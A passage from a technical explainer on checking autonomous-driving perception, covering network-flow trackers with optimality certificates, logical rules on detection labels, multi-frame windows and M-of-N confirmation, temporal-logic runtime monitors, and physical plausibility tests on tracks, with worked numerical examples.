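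The right-hand side is an upper bound on the total for every feasible output. Linear solvers can return values of $\lambda$ for which this bound equals the total they found, which proves that no feasible output has a higher total.

The example with two successive sightings at +1 has four equations, one for entering and one for leaving each detection, and the values −0.8, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 work. With these values, the adjusted scores are zero for the chosen start, first detection, link and end, 0.5 for the second detection, and negative for the two unused variables. The ceiling is 0.5, which equals the track's score.

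These four numbers are a certificate, which is evidence that a small, simple program can check. The certificate proves that the answer is the best one for the given candidates and scores, but it doesn't prove anything about what is on the road. If the network had wrongly scored both sightings at −3, an equally valid certificate would prove that deleting the pedestrian was optimal.

### Learning the scores

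Frossard and Urtasun trained neural networks to supply the scores. An existing detector proposes 3D boxes for vehicles from lidar and camera data. One network computes a detection score from the part of the camera image inside each box. Another computes a link score for each pair of boxes in successive frames, using their appearance and their positions, corrected for the car's own motion. The start and end costs are each a single learned number used for every detection.

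To train all of this together, they used a structured hinge loss. For the correct tracks $\hat{y}$, it is

$$L=\max_{y\in\mathcal{F}}\big[\Delta(y,\hat{y})+\theta^{\top}y-\theta^{\top}\hat{y}\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the Hamming distance, the number of yes-or-no decisions on which the two differ. The loss reaches zero only when the correct tracks outscore every feasible alternative by at least that number. Suppose the two linked sightings at +1 are a real car. The solver already keeps them, with 0.5 against 0 for an empty output. But the empty output differs in five decisions (two detections, the link, the start and the end), so the loss is 5 + 0 − 0.5 = 4.5, and training continues to raise those five scores.

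The search for the worst alternative $y^*$ is again a linear program, since the Hamming distance is a linear function of zeros and ones. The gradient with respect to the scores is $y^*-\hat{y}$. Training raises the scores of decisions that $y^*$ wrongly omits and lowers the scores of those it wrongly includes.

Frossard and Urtasun tested the method on KITTI, a public driving dataset, using 20 labelled sequences for training and validation and another 20 for the final test. They tracked only vehicles, so the results don't show how well the method tracks pedestrians. On the validation data, they compared training the networks jointly with training each one separately.

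| Measure | Separate training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Overall tracking accuracy (MOTA) | 69.02% | 70.66% |
| Ghost detections | 1,836 | 1,579 |
| Swapped identities | 97 | 54 |
| Vehicles tracked for over 80% of their path | 74.75% | 72.17% |
| Vehicles tracked for under 20% of their path | 3.20% | 4.85% |

Joint training cut ghosts by 14 percent and nearly halved the swapped identities, but the share of vehicles that the tracker mostly lost rose by half. Frossard and Urtasun consider this worthwhile for driving, because a track that merges two vehicles gives a badly wrong speed. That is a fair point about swapped identities, but the tracker misses a mostly lost vehicle for most of the time it is in view. The Hamming distance penalizes a deleted car and an accepted ghost equally, though an engineer could give deletions more weight and still have a linear program.

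All 1,579 ghosts satisfied the flow equations. So did the output for every vehicle that the tracker lost.

On the test set the method reached 76.15 percent MOTA, while the best competing method in the comparison reached 78.90 percent. The detector and networks date from 2018 or earlier, so the scores matter less today than the effect of joint training. Frossard and Urtasun left long occlusions and missing detections to future work.

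Later designs keep different parts of this method. *DSDNet* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends structured prediction to forecasting and planning, and penalizes forecasts in which road users collide. *PnPNet* (2020) keeps the joint matching and adds its search of the BEV features for missing detections. Designs with implicit tracking have no link variables, so an engineer can't apply the flow equations to their output.

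### Logical rules on labels

Even the labels on a single box can contradict each other. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2023), in *ROAD-R*, added 243 logical rules to a dataset of 22 driving videos in which each box carries some of 41 labels for the type of road user, its actions and its location. In logical notation the traffic-light rule is

$$\neg\,\text{red} \lor \neg\,\text{green},$$

One rule is "not red or not green", and most of the rules forbid a pair of labels from occurring together in this way. Others restrict an action to the road users capable of it. For example, anything that is crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. The 41 labels allow about 2.2 trillion combinations, of which the rules permit about 5 million.

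Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only rules that all the human labels satisfied. They had to drop "nothing can move towards and away from the car at once" because some labels wrongly broke it. They also left out "pedestrians cross at crossings", since people don't always do so. As a hard constraint, that rule would make the software reject a correct detection of someone crossing elsewhere.

Six video networks were then trained on the data without the rules. With a label threshold of 0.1, more than 90 percent of the predictions broke at least one rule, and at 0.9, 99 percent did. All six networks sometimes reported a light as both red and green. One of the more accurate networks broke rules more often than a less accurate one, so higher accuracy didn't guarantee fewer violations.

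The 90 percent figure is probably less serious than it sounds. Two of the rules require labels to be present: every box needs a type of road user, and everything except a traffic light needs a location. A box with no labels breaks exactly these two rules, and most predictions broke about two. Many of the violations, at least at high thresholds, may therefore be missing labels rather than contradictions. Missing labels are still a problem for the planner, but a different one from a light labeled both red and green.

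### Repairing the output

Giunchiglia and colleagues also tried correcting the labels after the network had produced them. They used a solver to find the combination of labels that the rules permitted and that changed the fewest predictions, which took about a millisecond at most. The output then always obeyed the rules, but average precision, the usual accuracy measure for detectors, fell for all six networks.

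Counting changes ignores how reliable each label is. If "red" scores 0.95 and "green" 0.55, dropping either one is a single change, so the solver may well drop the correct one. Weighting the changes by the network's record on each label stopped accuracy from falling, but the largest gain was only 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 100, from a starting level of about 30.

A repair can also remove a useful warning. When a network labels one light both red and green, at least one label is wrong, and a program can detect this without ground truth. Once the solver drops one label, the output looks like any other valid output. A runtime monitor should therefore read the labels before the repair and record the conflict.

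The rules, like the detector, have to fit the ODD, because a rule that holds in one place or condition can be wrong in another. Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues (2024) describe *PiShield*, a software package that adds rule-enforcing layers to a network, and give the example rule that a traffic light always shows exactly one colour. British signals show red and amber together just before green, and during a power cut they show nothing. In both cases a layer enforcing this rule would turn a correct output into a wrong one.

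### Rules in training and in the output layer

Engineers can also use the rules during training. A logical rule is either satisfied or violated, but a network outputs numbers between 0 and 1, so training needs a graded version of each rule. Fuzzy logic provides several, built on functions called t-norms. Consider the rule "not red or not green" for a traffic light. If "red" scores 0.9 and "green" 0.8, then "not red" scores 0.1 and "not green" 0.2. The Gödel version takes the larger value, so the rule is satisfied to degree 0.2. The Łukasiewicz version adds the two values, capped at 1, and gives 0.3. Training adds a penalty equal to 1 minus the result.

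In ROAD-R these penalties often improved accuracy, by up to 1.4 points, but the networks still broke rules in at least 90 percent of their predictions, because a penalty discourages violations without preventing them. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2024) reports that the penalties help more when labelled data is scarce. With 20 percent of the ROAD-R labels, the Gödel penalty raised average precision from 26.81 to 30.76. With all the labels, the same penalty lowered average precision from 33.39 to 32.16, and only the Łukasiewicz penalty still helped.

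Unlike penalties, an output layer that enforces the rules guarantees that outputs satisfy them. In *CCN+* (2024), Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues build the rules into the last layer and adapt the loss to match, so the network learns with the constraints in place. The PiShield paper reports that training with such a layer raised average precision on ROAD-R from 28.8 to 30.3. Geometric constraints are harder to enforce because the set of allowed outputs can have gaps. For example, if two solid objects can never occupy the same space, one car can be to the left or right of another but not overlapping it. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) lists some recent layers that can handle such sets.

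Exact layers have been slow on large problems. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) speeds them up by choosing the variables' values in a fixed order. Before the network runs, a program works out which values each variable may take, given the values of earlier variables. The layer then picks the highest-scoring value still allowed for each variable in turn.

This guarantees a valid output but not the best one. For example, suppose "car" scores 0.50, "pedestrian" 0.45 and "crossing" 0.95, and only pedestrians and cyclists can cross. If the layer selects the type of road user first, it selects "car" and must then reject "crossing", although "pedestrian, crossing" has a far higher total score. The flow tracker avoids this problem because its solver compares complete outputs.

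Konathala and colleagues did not test driving data, but one of their experiments measured how often valid outputs were also correct. The task was to find the path with the lowest total weight across a 30-by-30 map from a computer game. An ordinary network produced a valid path in 6.4 percent of cases, and two older exact layers ran out of time. With CASPER every path was valid, but only 12.1 percent were optimal. Konathala and colleagues left out methods in which a network estimates each square's weight and a solver finds the path, since they regard that as a different formulation. Frossard and Urtasun's tracker uses that other formulation. Its output is always optimal for the estimated scores, and the remaining errors come from the scores and the candidates.

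### Consistent descriptions of the wrong scene

A network can also satisfy a rule for the wrong reason. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives a simplified driving example in which the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. If the training data records only whether the car should stop, the network can learn to report "red light" in both cases. The decision to stop is then always correct and the rule always holds, but the pedestrian never appears in the output. A planner using this output may wait for a light to change when it should wait for a person to clear the road. Training on labels for pedestrians and lights as well would penalise this mistake.

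An output that misses a pedestrian can still satisfy the constraints. Setting every variable to zero satisfies the flow equations, so an empty road is always a feasible output. The 243 ROAD-R rules apply to boxes, so an output without boxes breaks none of them. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the detector proposes no candidate for her, the solver has no variable to set for her. An environment model that contains only the van can then satisfy the flow equations and all the rules, and the solver can correctly prove it optimal.

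Some constraints can require an object to be present. An engineer could allow a track to end only at the limit of the sensor's range or behind another object. Frossard and Urtasun mention both as likely places for a track to end, although their method applies the same penalty wherever a track ends. Such a rule would flag a car that disappears in the middle of an open road. It would help with the pedestrian only if the software had started a track for her before she went behind the van.

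## Windowing: judging perception over several frames

A window is the span of consecutive frames that an estimator or a monitor considers together. It gives the software several chances to detect a pedestrian. If the detector proposes no candidate for her in one frame, it may well propose one in the next, a tenth of a second later, because she and the car have moved and the lidar beams land on slightly different parts of her coat. A window also exposes contradictions between frames. An environment model with a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and one without her are each plausible alone, but if they come from successive frames and nothing has moved in front of her, at least one of them is wrong.

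### The M-of-N rule

Many trackers confirm a track, accepting the object as real, only after M detections in the last N frames, a rule described in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). The tracker in *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) outputs only confirmed tracks, so a real object counts as missed until its track is confirmed.

Suppose a detector finds each visible object with probability 0.9 per frame, and that frames are independent. A 3-of-5 rule misses an object if the detector finds it in at most two of the five frames:

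$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{5}{k}\,0.9^k\,0.1^{5-k} = 0.00001+0.00045+0.0081 \approx 0.0086$$

Suppose the detector misses 10 percent of objects in any one frame, and its errors are independent between frames. A rule that requires a detection in at least three of five frames then misses only 0.86 percent. The rule also removes most ghost objects. If a reflection produces a false box in 5 percent of frames, also independently, the chance that it appears in at least three of five is about 0.12 percent.

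Now let 5 percent of the objects be hard, so that the detector finds them with probability only 0.2. To keep the overall average at 0.9, it must find the others with probability 0.937. A test that counts detections frame by frame gives the same result as before. But the 3-of-5 rule misses 94.2 percent of the hard objects and 0.23 percent of the others, so the total is

$$0.05\times 0.942 + 0.95\times 0.0023 \approx 0.049.$$

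The rule now misses 4.9 percent of objects, nearly six times the share in the first calculation, and almost all the missed objects are hard ones. The table repeats both calculations for other rules, at ten frames a second.

| Rule | Misses, all objects alike | Misses, 5% of objects hard | Ghosts confirmed | Shortest delay after first sighting | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 10% | 10% | 5% | none | 0 m |
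| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 5.6% | 0.7% | 0.1 s | 1.5 m |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 4.9% | 0.12% | 0.2 s | 3 m |
| 3-of-10 | under 0.001% | 3.4% | 1.2% | 0.2 s | 3 m |
| 6-of-10 | 0.16% | 5.0% | under 0.001% | 0.5 s | 7.5 m |

Doubling the window from 3-of-5 to 3-of-10 nearly eliminates misses in theory, but when some objects are hard to detect, it only lowers them from 4.9 to 3.4 percent. It also confirms ten times as many ghosts. The delays are minimums because the detector may miss the object between sightings. With 3-of-5, the third sighting comes at least 0.2 seconds after the first.

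### Misses that persist

Checking several frames helps most when the cause of a miss changes from frame to frame, as when a few lidar beams happen to pass between a cyclist's wheels. When the cause persists, such as a pedestrian's bulky carnival costume or low sun shining into the camera, the network receives nearly the same input each time, so five frames provide little more evidence than one.

An engineer can check for this in labelled recordings by counting how often one miss directly follows another. If frames were independent, the detector in the example would miss an object in 10 percent of the frames that follow a miss. With the hard objects included, the figure is 36 percent.

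The error from assuming that misses are independent grows with the number of consecutive misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a stopped car ahead, a tracker that drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and a collision after five more. If misses are independent and the miss rate is 10 percent, the chance of 14 in a row is one in a hundred trillion. For an object that the detector misses 80 percent of the time, the chance is 4.4 percent. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for perception, treats the hazard as a sequence of errors. It asks developers for an explicit expression that links the probability of the sequence to the error rates in single frames. The expression may differ between driving conditions.

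Assuming independence can also make a tracker discard a real object. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, discuss a car in the KITTI dataset that a lidar detector found, lost for three frames and then found again. The detector probably missed it because the car was distant and its black paint absorbed the laser. Suppose that before the gap the tracker gives the car a 0.999 probability of existing, or odds of 999 to 1. If misses are independent with probability 0.05, each one multiplies the odds by 0.05, so three misses reduce them to about 1 to 8, a probability of 0.11. Motro and Ghosh instead give every object a hidden state, "detectable" or "not detectable", that tends to persist. This makes three misses in a row much less surprising, and the probability falls only to 0.875. Their tracker improved with each of the three detectors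 they tried. They argue that ghosts persist too, because a stationary object that resembles a car from one angle keeps resembling one until the angle changes.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) studies how such runs affect driving by replacing the perception module of the Apollo driving software with an error model in a simulator. Each object switches at random between detected and undetected, and the experimenter sets the share of time spent in each state separately from how long each state lasts on average. For example, an object can be undetected 10 percent of the time in gaps averaging either 0.2 seconds or 3 seconds. The average accuracy is the same, but at 15 m/s the car travels 3 metres during a 0.2-second gap and 45 metres during a 3-second gap. *PEM* (2023) uses a separate set of switching probabilities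 for each external condition, so gaps can be longer in conditions that impair perception.

### Sliding windows and SWTrack

The M-of-N rule assumes that the tracker correctly matches detections of the same object across frames. Most trackers make these matches one frame at a time and never revise them. If such a tracker swaps two pedestrians, it won't correct the mistake even when later frames would reveal it.

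A tracker with a sliding window keeps the last few frames and reconsiders the links among all of them whenever a new frame arrives, then drops the oldest. Papais, Ren and Waslander (2024), in *SWTrack*, build such a tracker in four steps:

1. It links detections from any two frames in the window, adjacent or not. It removes links between different classes and links that would require an implausible speed.
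2. It follows the remaining links to form candidate tracks and keeps at most 200 for each new detection.
3. It scores each candidate by how well the positions fit a steady motion, how confident the detector was, and how similar the object looks from frame to frame. A skipped frame lowers the score.
4. It picks the set of candidates with the highest total score in which no two tracks share a detection.

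Links across skipped frames can join two good sightings with an empty frame between them into one track, whereas the flow formulation in the previous section deleted both. But every skipped frame carries the same penalty, so the score still treats misses as independent.

The linear program that Papais and colleagues solve in the last step can have a fractional solution, although they state that the solution is always in whole numbers because the constraint matrix is totally unimodular. Let A be a detection in the first frame, B one in the second, and C and D two in the third. The candidates A–C, A–B–D and B–C each share a detection with both of the others, so the linear program may accept half of each, as with the three overlapping boxes in the previous section. For these candidates, the constraints on A, B and C form a matrix with determinant 2 or −2, so the full constraint matrix isn't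 totally unimodular. The tracker therefore needs the same check for fractions.

Papais and colleagues tested SWTrack on the nuScenes validation set, which is labeled at two frames a second. They compared it with the simple tracker that comes with CenterPoint, a lidar detector, and gave both trackers the same detections. A second comparison used detections from BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras. AMOTA scores here are out of 100.

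| Detections | Tracker | AMOTA | Ghosts | Misses | Swapped identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | CenterPoint | 63.8 | 18,612 | 22,928 | 760 |
| CenterPoint | SWTrack | 65.6 | 11,280 | 23,035 | 926 |
| BEVFusion | CenterPoint | 70.4 | 14,014 | 21,386 | 744 |
| BEVFusion | SWTrack | 71.6 | 12,986 | 19,621 | 849 |

With CenterPoint detections, the window removed 39 percent of the ghosts and left the number of misses almost unchanged. With BEVFusion detections, it cut misses by 8 percent. The number of swapped identities rose in both cases, even though the method is meant to improve the links. With BEVFusion detections, the score for pedestrians rose from 59.3 to 74.9, but the scores for all six other classes fell slightly.

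SWTrack re-evaluates old links but doesn't change its past outputs, which the car has already acted on. A fixed-lag estimator delays its report on each frame until a set number of later frames have arrived. At ten frames a second, a lag of five frames gives a better estimate of where everything was half a second ago, but a car travelling at 15 m/s has since covered 7.5 metres. For braking, the planner needs an estimate for the newest frame, which has the least evidence behind it.

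### Using later frames to find earlier misses

A check on recorded data has no such deadline, so it can use later frames to judge earlier ones. Suppose the onboard detector first reported the pedestrian beside the van in frame 30. An offline program can run the track backwards to estimate where she was in frames 20 to 29, then look for lidar points at those places. If the van blocked the view, the detector had nothing to find. If a dozen points lie where she should have been, the detector probably missed her for up to a second. This requires no labels, but it works only if the detector eventually finds her.

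Developers already use later frames to label data automatically. In *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021), Qi, Zhou and colleagues at Waymo run a large detector over the recording and link its detections into tracks. For a parked car, they merge the lidar points from every frame that shows it and fit a single box. For a moving car, a network refines the box in each frame using the frames before and after it. Given only the current frame, this network placed 80.7 percent of the boxes on moving vehicles accurately. Adding two frames on either side raised that to 84.3 percent, and using the whole track raised it to 85.7 percent. On five recordings that three experienced people relabelled, the automatic labels scored about one point below the human average.

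These figures mostly concern the accuracy of boxes, but *MotionSync* (Ahuja, Sudhakar and colleagues, 2026) also counts misses. It runs a tracker as it would run in the car, then uses the complete recording to smooth each track backwards in time, fill gaps and join fragments. On the KITTI test set, the refined output missed 578 cars, compared with 1,252 for the published online tracker it builds on. Interruptions in tracks fell from 438 to 61. Changes to the online stage account for some of the improvement, but that stage alone still left 391 interruptions, so most of the reduction came from using later frames.

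An engineer can therefore compare the two outputs of such a system to find likely misses in unlabelled recordings. A filled gap is a guess about where the object went, so the differences aren't ground truth. When Ahuja and colleagues turned off their check that the filled motion was physically possible, the program filled more gaps but swapped more identities. *BeyondSight* (2026) adds labels to nuScenes for objects while they are completely hidden. It measures errors in the filled positions by deleting known positions, reconstructing them and comparing the results with the originals. Objects that never reappear are harder, since their labels depend on a forecast.

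The offline window also fails when the cause of an error persists across frames. Ahuja and colleagues note that refinement can only work from the detections it is given, so an object that the detector misses in every frame has no track to extend. Qi and colleagues still found missed sitting pedestrians and heavily hidden objects, as well as ghosts shaped like cars. A ghost on a wall can be perfectly consistent over time, and Ahuja and colleagues remove such tracks with a separate network that labels individual lidar points.

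This matters when developers train the next detector on automatic labels. A detector trained only on human labels for 10 percent of the Waymo recordings had a precision score of 53.6. Adding unrefined tracks as labels for the other recordings raised the score to 59.1, and using refined tracks instead raised it to 62.4. But if the offline system also missed a pedestrian, the training data will label that spot as empty road.

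### Rules over several frames: TQTL and PerceMon

Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) is a notation for writing rules about a sequence of object lists. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) reports that Dokhanchi and colleagues developed it in 2018 because an established logic for signals couldn't express requirements on perception itself. Temporal logics have operators such as "always", "previously" and "until". TQTL adds "for every object in this frame" and "there is an object", and lets rules refer to each object's identity, class and confidence. Rules can also refer to the time elapsed since a marked frame.

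Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, present a runtime monitor for TQTL and for an extension that handles the areas and positions of boxes. One of their rules, in slightly simplified notation, is

$$\forall x:\ \big(P(x)>0.8 \,\land\, \text{inside}(x)\big)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{Prev}\big(\exists y:\ y=x \,\land\, P(y)>0.7\big).$$

$P$ is the detector's confidence, "inside" means away from the image margins, and $y=x$ means that $x$ and $y$ have the same identity. The formula means that if the current frame contains an object with confidence above 0.8 that is well inside the image, the previous frame must contain the same object with confidence above 0.7.

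This rule needs one frame of history, so the monitor stores two frames. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest requiring an object to have the correct class in at least four out of five frames, so the monitor must store five. Some rules also refer to later frames. At ten frames a second, checking that "every new object receives a class within one second" may require ten later frames, and the monitor can't always give a verdict until they arrive. PerceMon calculates how many frames to store from the rule's formula and accepts only rules that need a finite number.

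The first rule catches a missed detection only after the object reappears. Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian in frames 10 and 12 but misses her in frame 11. Frame 11 has no object $x$ for her, so the rule holds, and the alarm comes in frame 12. If she never reappears in the output, there is no alarm. The monitor also flags a correct detection if she steps out from behind a van in the middle of the image and the detector finds her at once with high confidence. Catching a disappearance as it happens requires the reverse rule, which checks that an object in the previous frame is still present in the current one. That rule belongs with the physical constraints on tracks.

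A second rule is meant to require that the box of an object $x$ overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30 percent. As printed, the formula requires only that the previous frame contain some object $y$ such that, if $y$ is the same object as $x$, the boxes overlap by that much. Any other object satisfies this because the "if" part is false, so the rule can never fail when the previous frame has two or more objects. Joining the two conditions with "and" instead of "if" would fix the rule. Engineers should test formal rules on recordings with known errors, because a rule, like the detector it monitors, can be wrong without any sign of failure.

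Balakrishnan and colleagues ran both rules on the output of YOLO, a camera-based detector, and DeepSORT, a tracker, in the CARLA driving simulator. In one scene a cyclist crossed a poorly lit road after sunset, and in another a partly hidden pedestrian stepped into the road. With an average of two objects in view, each rule took about 7 microseconds per frame. With five objects the rules took 14 and 23 microseconds, and with ten they took 540 and 630. Even 630 microseconds is less than 1 percent of the tenth of a second between frames, but the first rule's computing time rose almost fortyfold when the number of objects doubled from five to ten, far more than the fourfold rise one would expect from comparing all pairs. The experiment measured only computing time, not how many of the detector's errors the rules caught or how many alarms were false.

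Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied a richer successor logic to recordings and found inconsistent labels in public datasets. They also propose a rule that a new object must receive a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. This rule seems well suited to the Uber crash in Tempe, where the victim's label was still changing more than a second after the software first detected her. The software's output would have violated the rule, provided the tracker gave her one identity throughout. If each new label had started a new track, every track could have satisfied the rule.

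### Choosing the length of a window

A longer window collects more evidence, but each added frame helps less. Qi and colleagues' detector scored 74.6 for vehicles with one frame, 76.3 with five and 77.0 with ten. SWTrack's AMOTA rose from 70.5 with two frames to 71.6 with four and 71.8 with five. SWTrack took about 0.1 seconds to process four frames on a desktop processor, and Papais and colleagues report that using more than five took considerably more computation for little benefit. The number of possible tracks grows exponentially with the number of frames, so SWTrack has to discard most of them before it compares the rest.

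Old evidence also loses value as the scene changes. When a tracker has no new detection of an object, it usually assumes the object is still moving at its last known velocity and increases the uncertainty. If a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s stops just after she is last detected, the tracker's estimate of her position will be off by 1.35 metres after nine missed frames at ten frames per second. Deleting the track sooner avoids that error but loses track of a pedestrian who may be standing behind a parked car. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends tuning the time limit for deleting tracks to the scene.

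The length of the window also affects a monitor's sensitivity. If the alarm is raised only when an object is missing from more than half of the last 20 frames, a normal detector's flicker won't trigger it, but neither will a gap of a full second at ten frames a second. Raising the alarm after a single missing frame would catch that gap at once, but would also cause an alarm at every flicker. Engineers should state windows in seconds as well as frames. At ten frames a second, a 3-of-5 rule can confirm an object as soon as 0.2 seconds after the first sighting. At two frames a second, the rate of the nuScenes labels, the same rule takes at least a full second, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 15 metres.

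## Tracking under physical constraints

To detect that a pedestrian is missing from the latest frame, a program needs an estimate of where she should be. A tracker already predicts each object's next position to compare it with the new detections. A checker can use the same predictions to test whether the objects in the environment model move, persist and disappear as real objects do.

### The tracking cycle

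Most trackers repeat five steps for each new frame:

1. Predict: the tracker moves each track forward to the time of the new frame, usually at constant velocity, and increases its uncertainty.
2. Match: it pairs the new detections with the predicted positions, either greedily or by solving for the best overall assignment.
3. Update: it shifts each matched track from the predicted position towards the detection and corrects the velocity.
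4. Start: it opens a new track for each detection left over, which an M-of-N rule may still have to confirm.
5. Delete: it removes any track that has gone too long without a detection, for instance after the nine consecutive misses in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*.

The usual tool for the prediction and the update is the Kalman filter, which weights the prediction and the detection by their uncertainty. Suppose that along one axis the predicted position has a standard deviation of 0.4 metres and the detection one of 0.3 metres. The filter then moves the estimate by a fraction

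$$K=\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2+0.3^2}=0.64$$

of the difference between them. If the tracker predicts a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and the detector places her at 20.5 metres, the new estimate is 20.32 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.24 metres.

The filter works well as long as the detection belongs to the person it is tracking. If the matching step picks someone else's detection, the filter averages two people's positions and calculates a velocity that neither of them has.

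### What a checker can require of a track

*PhysTrace* (2026), a paper on judging the physics of computer-generated video, describes four principles that also apply to traffic. Objects continue to exist when hidden, keep properties such as shape and colour, move without jumps, and don't pass through one another. The table lists tests on tracks based on these principles, with an error each test can expose and a real event that would also fail the test.

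| Constraint | Error it can expose | Real event that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and acceleration stay within limits | A wrong match makes a pedestrian jump 3 m in a tenth of a second | A car hits a lorry and stops within a metre |
| Solid bodies do not overlap | The detector reports one van twice, as a van and a car | A recovery truck loads a car |
| An object in view does not disappear | The detector loses a pedestrian in glare | A passenger gets into a taxi |
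| An object does not appear in open view | The detector finds a cyclist two seconds late | A driver steps out of a parked car |
| An object keeps its class | A pedestrian becomes a "vehicle" | A cyclist dismounts and walks |

Each test needs some tolerance. If two cars stand 30 centimetres apart and the edge of each box may be 20 centimetres off, two correct detections can overlap by 10 centimetres. A checker that permits such overlaps will also accept a ghost object that overlaps a real one by the same amount.

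The rule about disappearance needs exceptions because objects pass behind other objects and leave sensor range. To check whether an object is hidden behind another, a checker can draw a line from the sensor to the object's predicted position and test whether anything else in the environment model crosses it. If the model contains a van that does not exist between the car and the pedestrian, or places a real van a metre too far to one side, the checker will accept her disappearance as normal.

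Psychologists and robotics researchers call the underlying idea object permanence. *BeyondSight* defines it for driving models. Let $o_t^i$ be 1 if at least one lidar or radar return at time $t$ comes from object $i$, and 0 otherwise, and let $\mathcal{R}_t$ be the set of objects that the model maintains. Then for every object and time,

$$\big(o_t^i=0 \,\land\, \exists\, t'<t:\ o_{t'}^i=1\big)\ \Rightarrow\ \exists\, r_t^i\in\mathcal{R}_t .$$

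The definition requires an object that the sensors could once observe to stay in the model while they can't. Taken literally, it also covers a car that turned off the road ten minutes ago, so a practical rule needs a limit on time or distance. A vehicle on the road also can't check the definition as written, because doing so requires knowing which lidar returns come from which object, and in nuScenes that information comes from the labels. An onboard checker can require permanence only for objects that already have a track.

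### The innovation test

The difference between the measured and the predicted position is the innovation, $\nu = z-\hat{z}$. Half a metre may be a large innovation for a parked car and a small one for a cyclist who has been hidden for a second, so trackers divide it by its expected size. The normalised square of the innovation is

$$d^2=\nu^{\top}S^{-1}\nu,$$

where $S$ is the covariance of the innovation, the sum of the uncertainty in the prediction and in the measurement. With the standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.3 metres above, the innovation has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.16+0.09}=0.5$ metres.

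Now take two axes, along the road and across it, with independent errors and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres each. The detection agrees with the prediction along the road but lies 1.5 metres to one side. Then

$$d^2=\left(\frac{1.5}{0.5}\right)^2+\left(\frac{0}{0.5}\right)^2=9.0.$$

If the errors follow a normal distribution, $d^2$ for a correct match has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceeds a limit $t$ with probability $e^{-t/2}$. The 95 percent limit is therefore 5.99 and the 99 percent limit is 9.21. A value of 9.0 is above the 95 percent limit but within the 99 percent limit, and about one correct match in 90 would produce a value at least as high.

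With a 99 percent limit, the tracker accepts the detection and moves the pedestrian's estimated position 0.96 metres sideways, which may be enough to shift it from the pavement into the road. With a 95 percent limit, the tracker keeps her at the predicted position and opens a new track for the detection. The environment model may then contain her twice, or only at the predicted position until the new track is confirmed.

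The same limits would work poorly as alarm thresholds. With 20 objects and ten frames a second, a monitor performs 200 tests a second, so even if every match is correct, about ten tests a second exceed the 95 percent limit and two exceed the 99 percent limit. Reducing this to one false alarm an hour would require raising the limit to about 27, and an error along one axis would then have to reach 2.6 metres to cause an alarm. The calculation also assumes that errors follow a normal distribution even far out in the tails, but real detectors probably make large errors more often than that distribution predicts.

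### Real motion outside the limits

A tight limit also rejects objects that do something unusual. Suppose a lorry hides the car ahead for 0.6 seconds while the car brakes at 8 m/s². The car reappears 1.44 metres short of the position predicted by constant velocity, moving 4.8 m/s slower. If the tracker has kept the standard deviation at 0.5 metres, $d^2$ is 8.3 and the 95 percent limit rejects the match. The old track then continues at the old speed as a ghost, while the tracker treats the real car as a new, unconfirmed object with no known velocity. The tracker therefore fails when the planner most needs information about the car's braking.

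The usual remedy is to let the uncertainty grow with the length of the gap. If the tracker allows for accelerations with a standard deviation of 4 m/s², a 0.6-second gap adds 0.72 metres of uncertainty. The combined standard deviation is then 0.88 metres, $d^2$ falls to 2.7, and the tracker accepts the match. But with the same 95 percent limit, the tracker now accepts any detection within about 2.1 metres of the prediction, up from 1.2 metres, so it can more easily match a neighbouring motorcycle by mistake.

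Fixed limits on acceleration cause a similar problem in collisions. A car that hits a stationary lorry at 20 m/s and stops within a metre decelerates at about 200 m/s², far more than its brakes could achieve. A checker with a realistic braking limit will flag this as impossible. If it then discards the new measurement, the environment model will show the car still moving after it has crashed. It is much safer for the checker to keep the object in the model, mark its speed as doubtful and have the planner slow the autonomous vehicle.

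### Intel's plausibility monitor

Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, measured how well such limits expose errors. Their monitor, developed at Intel Labs, has one part that compares objects with lidar data and another that uses only each object's recent motion. The second part calculates acceleration and turn rate from two successive reports of an object's speed and heading. It then uses these values to predict the second position from the first. It flags the object if

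- the acceleration or braking exceeds 7 m/s²,
- the turn rate exceeds 90 degrees in 0.2 seconds, or
- the predicted and reported positions differ by more than their combined error margins.

The second limit would allow a car to turn a full circle in 0.8 seconds. It has to be this loose because Buerkle and colleagues assume a heading error of 10 degrees. Two such errors a tenth of a second apart can make an object that is going straight appear to turn at about 140 degrees per second.

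Measurement error also loosens the acceleration limit. The check only flags a change of speed that exceeds the limit by more than the margin of error. If each reported speed may be off by $\sigma_v=1$ m/s, the smallest sudden error that it can catch over a tenth of a second is

$$\Delta v_{\min}=7\times0.1+\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_v\approx 2.1\ \text{m/s}.$$

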